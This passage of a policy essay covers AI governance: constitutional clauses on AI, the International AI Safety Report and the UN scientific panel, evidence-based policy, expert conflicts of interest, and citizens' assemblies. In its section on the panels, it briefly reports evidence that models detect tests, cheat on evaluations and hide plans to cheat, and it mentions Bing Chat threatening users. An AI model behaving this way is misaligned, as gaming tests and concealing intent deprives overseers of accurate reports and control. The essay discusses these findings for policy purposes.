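| Greece, Article 5B | Waiting for the next parliament | Unclear, since it names nobody |
| Minnesota, SF 4114 | Apparently stalled | The state, against a claim of free speech |
| Portugal, article on computers | In force since 1976, revised since | Anyone with data in the records |
| Chile, brain activity | In force since 2021 | Individuals, together with older rights |
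| Geneva, digital integrity | Approved in 2023 | Individuals in the canton |

### What is worth entrenching

The case for putting rules on AI in a constitution is that people have easily undone other kinds. The EU postponed its duty of human oversight, President Trump revoked an order on reporting large training runs, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. In each case, people postponed or dropped the rule when keeping it would have been a burden to someone. They could have dropped a constitutional duty too, but only with much broader agreement.

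Putting safeguards in a constitution also protects people the majority tends to forget. Few voters will ever have an account frozen by mistake, so a government that saves money with a faulty program can lose the support of everyone it harms and still win the next election. The people harmed therefore need to rely on courts more than on elections.

The main argument against a constitutional clause on AI is that a mistake in it lasts as long as the protection does. Greece is a severe example, because its constitution forbids a new revision until five years after the last one ended. If the next parliament finishes the current revision in late 2027, nobody can start correcting Article 5B until late 2032, and the correction will then need two parliaments with an election in between. AI changes a lot in five years. A parliament that wrote a detailed clause in December 2021, before ChatGPT existed,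 would probably have written it about facial recognition.

The danger in entrenching a term like "artificial intelligence" in Minnesota's constitution is that new technology could extend the amendment far beyond what voters approved, even if its wording stayed the same. In 2026 a judge can more or less separate AI text from other text. But if most word processors soon complete people's sentences for them, an exclusion for "artificial intelligence" might cover nearly everything that anyone in the state writes.

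Vague clauses that are hard to amend also raise a democratic objection, because judges end up making the policy. A Greek court that found a detailed duty of risk assessment in Article 5B might do a good job, but nobody elected the judges to design it, and parliament could not easily reverse them. A government can also use a grand constitutional clause as an excuse for not passing the laws that would give it effect.

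The Greek draft contains almost nothing that could become outdated, but this also leaves courts almost nothing to enforce. Parliament could do better by putting a specific right in the constitution and leaving the procedures to ordinary law. The clause could read: "Anyone affected by a decision of a public authority may have it reviewed by an official who can reverse it and must give reasons." This doesn't mention AI, but it would cover every decision by a public authority, and the guesthouse owner could rely on it in court. An ordinary law could then set deadlines and decide which small matters, such as parking fines, need only a quick check.

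Such a clause would do nothing about frontier models, whose makers are mostly abroad and whose worst failures would not take the form of a decision addressed to one person. A compute threshold or a list of required tests for these models does not belong in a constitution, as California's figure of 10^26 has already shown. At most, a constitution could usefully give the state the power to order the shutdown of a dangerous system, under conditions set by law and subject to quick court review. This power would not need updating each time models improved. It would also make it harder for a company to argue that a shutdown order was unconstitutional, which Minnesota's lawmakers were trying to prevent.

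Greece's next parliament will settle the final text of Article 5B, so it could still rewrite the article along these lines. The failure to reach 180 votes may even help, because a government that needs PASOK's votes will have to offer something for them. PASOK already wants the state to publish its documents without waiting for a request. If that rule covered automated decisions, the woman on Naxos could at least find out that a program had read her electricity bill.

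## Expert panels, citizens' assemblies and who should decide

If a Greek court ever has to decide whether the state has done enough to reduce the risks of AI, the judges will need specialists to explain the risks. Legislators who write a compute threshold need the same help, and so do most of the governments that sign summit declarations. Two international panels now assess the science, and both leave governments to decide what to do about the findings.

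### The report that came out of Bletchley

Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the first summit and runs its secretariat through the AI Security Institute, according to the report's Office of the Chair. Yoshua Bengio leads the writers. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated one person to an advisory panel. Australia nominated Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency.

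The nominees give technical feedback, but the experts who write the report have full discretion over its content. A government can have its nominee challenge the evidence for a finding, but it can't remove the finding. Governments have more power over the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) because they approve its summary for policymakers line by line.

The International AI Safety Report comes out in full each year. In autumn 2025 its writers added two shorter updates because the field was moving too quickly for an annual report, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

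The scientists describe growing experimental evidence that models can tell a test from real use, cheat on tests of their performance and learn to hide their plans to cheat. But they think the evidence is still too thin to determine whether such abilities would grow into a loss of control. They also find it difficult to say how likely a model must be to undermine control before governments should require safeguards. The ministers at Seoul had hoped to settle such thresholds within months, but two years later the scientists could not supply them either.

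### The UN's forty scientists

In February 2026, the UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to three-year terms, choosing them from the secretary-general's shortlist. They come from 37 countries, according to Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

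Governments had argued about how independent the panel should be. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted governments to give it some guidance and play a larger part in nominating experts, while richer countries fiercely opposed giving governments any way to influence it. Under the final arrangement, members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government.

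The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The IPCC spends six or seven years on each assessment, which leaves time for an extensive review of drafts. The AI panel had about three months, and it describes its first report as a basis for wider consultation with outside experts. The United Nations (2026) expects a comprehensive report in 2027. The short schedule is probably the right choice, since a six-year assessment of AI would describe models that nobody uses any more, but it means that fewer people had a chance to find mistakes in the first report.

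The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) is blunter about control than the Safety Report. It says that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that science offers no guarantee that agents will follow their instructions. The panel also doubts much of what is called human oversight, since putting a reviewer at the end of a process, or at every step, does not automatically improve the outcome. It would assign people to tasks that are highly uncertain, depend on context or ethical judgement, or cannot yet be checked automatically. It also wants outsiders to be able to measure oversight, which the EU's Article 14 has not yet made possible.

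According to a summary by Tanner and colleagues, participants at the Brookings meeting in July thought that international discussions of AI risk were converging, partly because of the UN panel's report and the Safety Report. But the two reports are not independent. Bengio leads both groups, and the UN panel cites the Safety Report for several of its main points, including the claim that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

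The Carnegie Endowment (2024) recommended keeping two separate reports. It argued that a UN process would be too slow for the science of advanced AI, and that if one organisation ran both, the report on risk might become slower, less focused and less independent. Having two panels protects against delay, but they are less useful as a check on each other because they share a chair.

### Findings without recommendations

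The General Assembly asked the UN panel to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, so the co-chairs declined to recommend any policies when they presented the report. According to Tanner and colleagues, they argued that recommendations would politicise the panel's role as a source of evidence.

It is sensible for the panel to avoid recommending policies. If it recommended licensing for frontier models, a government opposed to licensing would have a motive to attack the finding that nobody can reliably control them. The panel's forty members also include scientists from the United States, China and Russia, who can agree on experimental results much more easily than on what their governments should do about them. The drawback is that a government can accept every finding without acting on any of them.

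The members did not keep entirely to their rule. They write that agentic AI "demands action" and that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems. They also call a UN platform a "promising option" for regular talks between governments, scientists and developers. These are effectively recommendations, and the last one favours the UN, which created the panel.

Bengio has also taken political positions outside the panel. He supported California's SB 1047 and signed the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Scientists are entitled to political opinions, and a panel that excluded everyone who held them would have few members who knew the subject. But a government that dislikes the panel's findings can easily cite Bengio's positions as a reason to dismiss them.

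### Acting early or waiting for proof

Both panels describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early, on weak evidence, may impose useless or unnecessary rules, but if they wait for proof, it may come from a disaster.

Acting early has already caused the EU some problems, because it had to postpone its human oversight requirement when the technical standards were lacking.

The faster AI changes, the more delays in regulating it matter. In July the UN panel cited a study which found that the length of certain software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. *AI Warnings Demand Public Control*, a Norwegian commentary by Teige, reports that by November the evaluators at METR had put the doubling time for selected computer tasks at about 3.6 months. At that rate, the length doubles five times in eighteen months, a 32-fold increase. If a parliament took eighteen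 months to turn a study into a law, the law would apply to agents far more capable than those in the study. METR's figure covers tasks at which agents succeed only half the time, and much of the world's work is nothing like these tasks, but the delay would matter even if the true rate were half as fast.

### The quarrel over "evidence-based" policy

In 2024, Rishi Bommasani, later the first author of California's expert report, and sixteen other researchers called for AI policy based on science and evidence. They argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting a "highly committal policy" to address it. Newsom had used similar language when he vetoed SB 1047.

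Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that a standard like this can prevent governments from ever getting the evidence. Companies hold much of it and choose what to release. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others, and a good record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger's nine successful missions were one reason engineers neglected the warnings before it exploded in 1986.

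Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent years calling for more research to delay regulation. The comparison is a fair warning about motives, but it doesn't show that AI is as dangerous as tobacco.

Their solution depends on distinguishing what they call substantive rules, which govern what a developer may do, from process rules, which govern how it must do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Not knowing whether an ingredient is harmful may be a reason to delay banning it, but not to delay the label, because the label produces information.

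They list fifteen process rules for AI. For instance, developers would have to register frontier models, document how they would shut one down, commission outside risk assessments and report serious incidents. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of the fifteen as of February 2025. Britain and the United States had each adopted one, the creation of a government institute for AI.

Compulsion matters here because lawyers commonly advise company staff not to put dangers in writing, in case an opponent uses the document in court. If the law requires the document, and courts or the public can see it, the company's best protection is to reduce the danger it describes. California's SB 53 has only part of this mechanism, because the summaries of internal risks that companies send to the state are confidential.

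Bommasani's group published a fuller statement in July 2025. Its three new co-authors, Jennifer Chayes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Scott Singer, had just worked on the California report with Bommasani and colleagues. The group now acknowledged that others had used demands for evidence to justify inaction, gave the tobacco and fossil fuel industries as examples, and cited the paper by Casper and colleagues. It also repeated much of the California report's advice on testing, disclosure, monitoring and outside research, most of which would fit on the list of fifteen.

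The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest, but they still differ on thresholds. Bommasani's group warns against relying entirely on training computation or cost to decide which developers a rule covers. Casper and colleagues reply that for a process rule, the worst result is some unnecessary paperwork. California's SB 53 has since had a worse result. It had the wrong trigger, so it collected nothing after the break-in at Hugging Face.

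Neither side says how much evidence would justify a ban or an order to stop. Bommasani's group comes closest to an answer by suggesting that governments agree in advance on what they will do if particular evidence appears. People who disagree about whether a model will ever help a novice build a weapon can still agree on what should happen if a test shows that one does. The safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul follow the same logic, but each company writes its own.

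### The case for relying on experts

The simplest argument for giving experts a large role is that few other people understand the systems. Even OpenAI's engineers took until July to work out what some unusual traffic in May meant. Most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to follow the subject, and 118 countries take no part in the major discussions on AI governance, according to the United Nations report.

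Experts can also spot drafting mistakes that others would miss. Somebody who builds these systems would probably have pointed out that Sanders and Casar's proposed ban on deceptive models covers a poker program. Specialists with fixed terms don't face elections, so they can recommend a precaution even if nobody will notice its benefits for ten years.

Deciding which experts to believe is harder. Paal Kvarberg, who runs a forecasting tournament at the University of Oslo, suggests giving more weight to people who have repeatedly made accurate predictions. Teige thinks this is a sound start, because anyone can check a forecast that has a date and a probability, while we learn much less from a title or a confident television appearance. But the method works best when events will soon settle the question, which is not the case for the most important warnings about AI.

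### When the experts disagree

In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Some estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and their median answer was 5%. Others answered a narrower question, about the same outcome happening because people could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

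The narrower question produced the higher number, but it should have produced the lower one, since failing to control AI is only one way in which AI could cause such an outcome. This inconsistency suggests that many respondents did not have a settled estimate in mind.

Forecasters with excellent records also disagree with the specialists. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, AI specialists gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the forecasters gave 0.38%. Months of discussion hardly brought the two groups' estimates closer.

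Economists are no more united about the effects of AI. The UN panel reports forecasts that range from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply. In one large survey of forecasts, most of the disagreement was between people who assumed the same rate of progress in AI but differed about how labour markets would absorb it. Better measurements of AI itself would therefore not have settled the argument.

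All this is a good reason not to base a law on one expert's estimate, but it doesn't justify ignoring experts. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and one who puts it at 20% can both want outside testing and incident reports. In the AI Impacts survey, about 70% of respondents wanted AI safety research to get more priority. They disagreed much less about this than about the chance of extinction.

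Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further and argue that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable for governments to use at all. Casper and colleagues quote their conclusion: "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions." Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from records of millions of drivers, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics and old craters. Extinction by AI has no past cases and no accepted theory, so any estimate of its chance can only come from somebody's judgement.

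A forecaster's record does not solve this, because rare events hardly test it. Suppose one forecaster gives every new technology a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster, and another says 1 in 10,000. If fifty technologies arrive and none causes a disaster, that does little to vindicate the second forecaster, because there was about a 60% chance of this outcome even if the first was right. Telling the two apart would take hundreds of cases, and if a disaster caused human extinction, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts with the outcome.

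Teige cites some direct evidence for this, a September 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute that compared forecasts about AI with what had happened since. On the questions that had been resolved, the study found no statistically significant link between people's accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. This weakens the case for Kvarberg's proposal, at least for judging that risk. But the study also found that both the specialists and the proven forecasters had underestimated AI progress, so low estimates are not a safe default either.

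A minister might agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about the numbers but still have to decide whether to act. Doing nothing is also a bet that the risk is small or the precautions are useless. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help under many different assumptions. Incident reports and protection for whistleblowers clearly qualify. A permanent ban on superintelligence is worth its drawbacks only if the danger is large, so it doesn't qualify, and a government considering one has to estimate the danger, at least roughly.

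### Who pays the experts

The second worry about experts is their financial interests. Casper and colleagues found that the 2024 call for evidence-based policy did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to companies. One of the five was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI businesses. The 2025 version did disclose such interests, and at least eight of its twenty authors had them.

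Avoiding these ties altogether would be hard. Casper and colleagues cite research finding that a large majority of the academic computer scientists it examined had at some time received money from big technology companies or worked for one. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that one of the field's largest conferences take on the task of forming a consensus. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers there.

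UN Secretary-General António Guterres introduced the UN panel as "fully independent", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). The panel's report lists each member's country but not their employer. Several members have held senior posts in the industry: Joëlle Barral has directed research at Google DeepMind, Silvio Savarese has been chief scientist at Salesforce, and Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud business.

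A week after the report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) published a detailed critique, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, on the website Tech Policy Press. They acknowledge that the panel named its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with roots in technology wealth). But the panel did not publish the amounts, any conditions or declarations of its members' interests. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database. Tucker and colleagues stress that they have no evidence of capture, but they object that the public has to take the panel's independence on trust.

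They also object that the panel smoothed over its disagreements, although documenting disagreement is part of its mandate. In the report, the panel presents a "broad consensus" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point, so readers can't tell how many members doubted a given finding. The panel also warns that developers test their own models, but it relies on developers' figures for many of its claims.

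Most of these criticisms are fair. The strongest is about undeclared interests, a problem the panel could fix in a few weeks. Its reliance on developers' figures is harder to fix because companies often hold the only data, though the panel could label each figure with its source. Tucker and colleagues are less convincing when they say that the panel covers the everyday harms of existing systems much less thoroughly than frontier AI, since it devotes long passages to children, languages, discrimination and elections.

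The critics propose that the panel publish its methods, the records of its discussions and any minority opinions. They also want a standing committee on conflicts of interest that can make members step aside, pooled funding in place of national donations, and a firewall between the scientists and the UN office that now provides their secretariat. The article discloses that Virginia Dignum, one of the critics, sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and that Tech Policy Press has itself received money from the Omidyar Network. The critics want similar disclosure from the panel.

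Excluding everyone with a company connection would remove the bias, but it would also exclude many of the people who know how frontier models work. A panel could instead hear such people as witnesses and leave the conclusions to members without a stake. It would still need the companies to share their data. When METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to Teige. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was desirable.

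### How much risk to accept

Even with better disclosure, people could disagree about how much danger a country should tolerate. Two ministers might agree that releasing a medical AI model would save 2,000 lives a year but would also carry a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping someone kill a million people. That risk averages 1,000 deaths a year, half the number of lives saved. One minister would release the model. The other would refuse, because a million deaths at once could destroy the country in a way that scattered deaths do not, or because the people at risk never agreed to it. Scientists could not show that either minister was wrong, because the two agree on the facts and disagree about which risks are acceptable.

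Teige concludes that a company should supply evidence and access, while accountable public institutions should have the authority to accept risks on society's behalf. The same reasoning applies to scientists, who know more than other people about how likely a harm is but not about how much it matters.

Defenders of expert authority can reasonably reply that facts and values don't separate so neatly. Somebody has to decide how strong the evidence of danger must be before a model fails a test, and that choice favours either caution or speed. A panel also makes a value judgement when it decides which risks to put in the executive summary. If experts will make such choices anyway, it may be better to give them the authority openly and hold them responsible.

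At present, though, scientists seldom make this choice. The UN panel observes that private firms decide on most safeguards and on when to release a model. The objection that experts have no mandate to set the acceptable risk applies at least as strongly to these firms.

### Juries in England and an assembly in Taiwan

Ordinary polls are a poor way to find out what risks people would accept. Respondents to the polls on banning superintelligence, for example, didn't have to weigh the ban against anything else. The organisers of a citizens' assembly or jury choose a smaller group, partly at random, so that it resembles the population. Members can question experts and have days to discuss a problem before they vote. In a deliberative poll, a larger group answers the same questions before and after discussing the issue.

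Deliberation can change people's opinions substantially. In the late 1990s, electricity companies in Texas held a series of deliberative polls on where the state should get its power. The share of participants willing to pay more each month for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. In 1999 the legislature required more renewable power, and Texas went on to lead the country in wind energy.

In 2019, Britain's data protection regulator and a group of health researchers convened two citizens' juries on AI, in Manchester and Coventry, each with 18 people who met for five days. The jurors had to choose between very accurate AI systems that gave no explanation for their decisions and less accurate systems that explained more. They considered this choice for diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, screening job applicants, and deciding which offenders should go to a rehabilitation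 programme.

For the two medical uses, the jurors preferred accuracy. For decisions about jobs and offenders, they valued an explanation at least as highly, partly because it can help rejected applicants learn and help people find bias. Many specialists had assumed that the public would want explanations in every setting, but this was a question about values that no engineer could have answered for the jurors. The outcome was modest. The regulator took the results into account in its 2020 guidance on explaining AI decisions, which tells organisations to fit the explanation to the setting.

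The jurors still depended on experts to frame the question. The organisers had told them that more accurate systems give less explanation of their decisions, and the jurors could not check this. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that for many decisions based on records such as criminal histories, a simple model that anyone can read is about as accurate as an opaque one. If she is right, the jury on offenders did not need to choose between accuracy and explanation.

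Taiwan's assembly had a larger effect. In March 2024 the digital ministry sent random phone numbers 200,000 text messages about false information online, including scam advertisements that used AI to imitate celebrities. It selected about 450 of the volunteers to form a group that resembled the population, and they met online for a day in groups of about ten. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, has said that more than 85% of them supported the main measures, such as making platforms verify who pays for an advertisement. In July parliament passed an anti-fraud law that requires this verification and can make platforms liable for losses.

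The government already wanted to act against fraud, so the assembly probably did not cause the law by itself. But the assembly made it harder for platforms to argue that the public would see the rules as censorship. Here too, officials and specialists had to work out whether a platform could verify every advertiser, and lawyers had to draft the rules.

Both exercises dealt with harms that people can easily imagine, and loss of control would be a harder subject. A jury could not judge whether a model had cheated on a safety test, and it would hear very different views depending on whether the organisers invited Bengio or Narayanan to speak. Inviting both would help, but the organisers would still choose how to frame the question. Voters also do not elect assembly members and cannot remove them, which is a good reason to let an assembly advise a parliament but not replace it.

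### Three ways to divide the work

Governments can combine expertise and public authority in different ways, depending on who sets the acceptable risk.

| Arrangement | Who sets the acceptable risk | Existing example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts decide | Experts, under a broad mandate | A central bank that sets interest rates | Voters cannot easily reverse a judgement about values |
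| Experts advise, politicians decide | Politicians | Both international panels, and California's working group | Politicians can keep only the convenient advice |
| Citizens set aims, experts find means | Voters or their representatives, sometimes after an assembly | Britain's limit on embryo research | Experts can change the aim while putting it into practice |

Letting experts decide is the fastest arrangement, and it suits central banks because they have a narrow task and a numerical target. If inflation stays at 8% when the target is 2%, everybody can see that the bank has failed. An AI authority that had to "keep AI safe" would have no such target, so it could be far too strict or far too lax for years before anyone could prove it.

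Politicians usually make the decisions after taking expert advice, which keeps responsibility with people voters can remove. But they often adopt only part of the advice, as California's working group found with its advice on outside evaluation, and the European Commission can ignore a written warning from its scientific panel. Requiring a government to publish its reasons for rejecting such a warning would at least make the rejection more embarrassing.

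Britain's limit on embryo research shows how citizens can set an aim that experts then carry out. In the 1980s a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock considered how long scientists should be allowed to grow a human embryo for research. The committee could not get the answer from biology, because an embryo develops gradually. It proposed fourteen days, Parliament put the limit into law in 1990, and a specialist authority has licensed each research project since. Scientists can argue for a longer limit, but they can't reinterpret the existing one, because it is a fixed number of days.

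AI policy needs aims that are easy to check, which rules out a probability of extinction, for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give. A parliament could instead decide, perhaps after a citizens' assembly, that no company may release a model that helps novices complete more of the steps towards a biological weapon than an ordinary search engine does. Experts would design a safe version of the test, run it and publish the result. Citizens would decide what to do when the result was unclear, which is largely a question of whether the company or the public should bear the risk of error. Such a rule would stop companies from deciding for themselves what counts as "meaningful" help.

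A citizens' assembly would be far too slow for an emergency in which AI agents are already inside somebody else's systems. For those cases, a legislature could let a named official halt a system immediately on technical advice, and require the official to justify the decision to parliament within two weeks.
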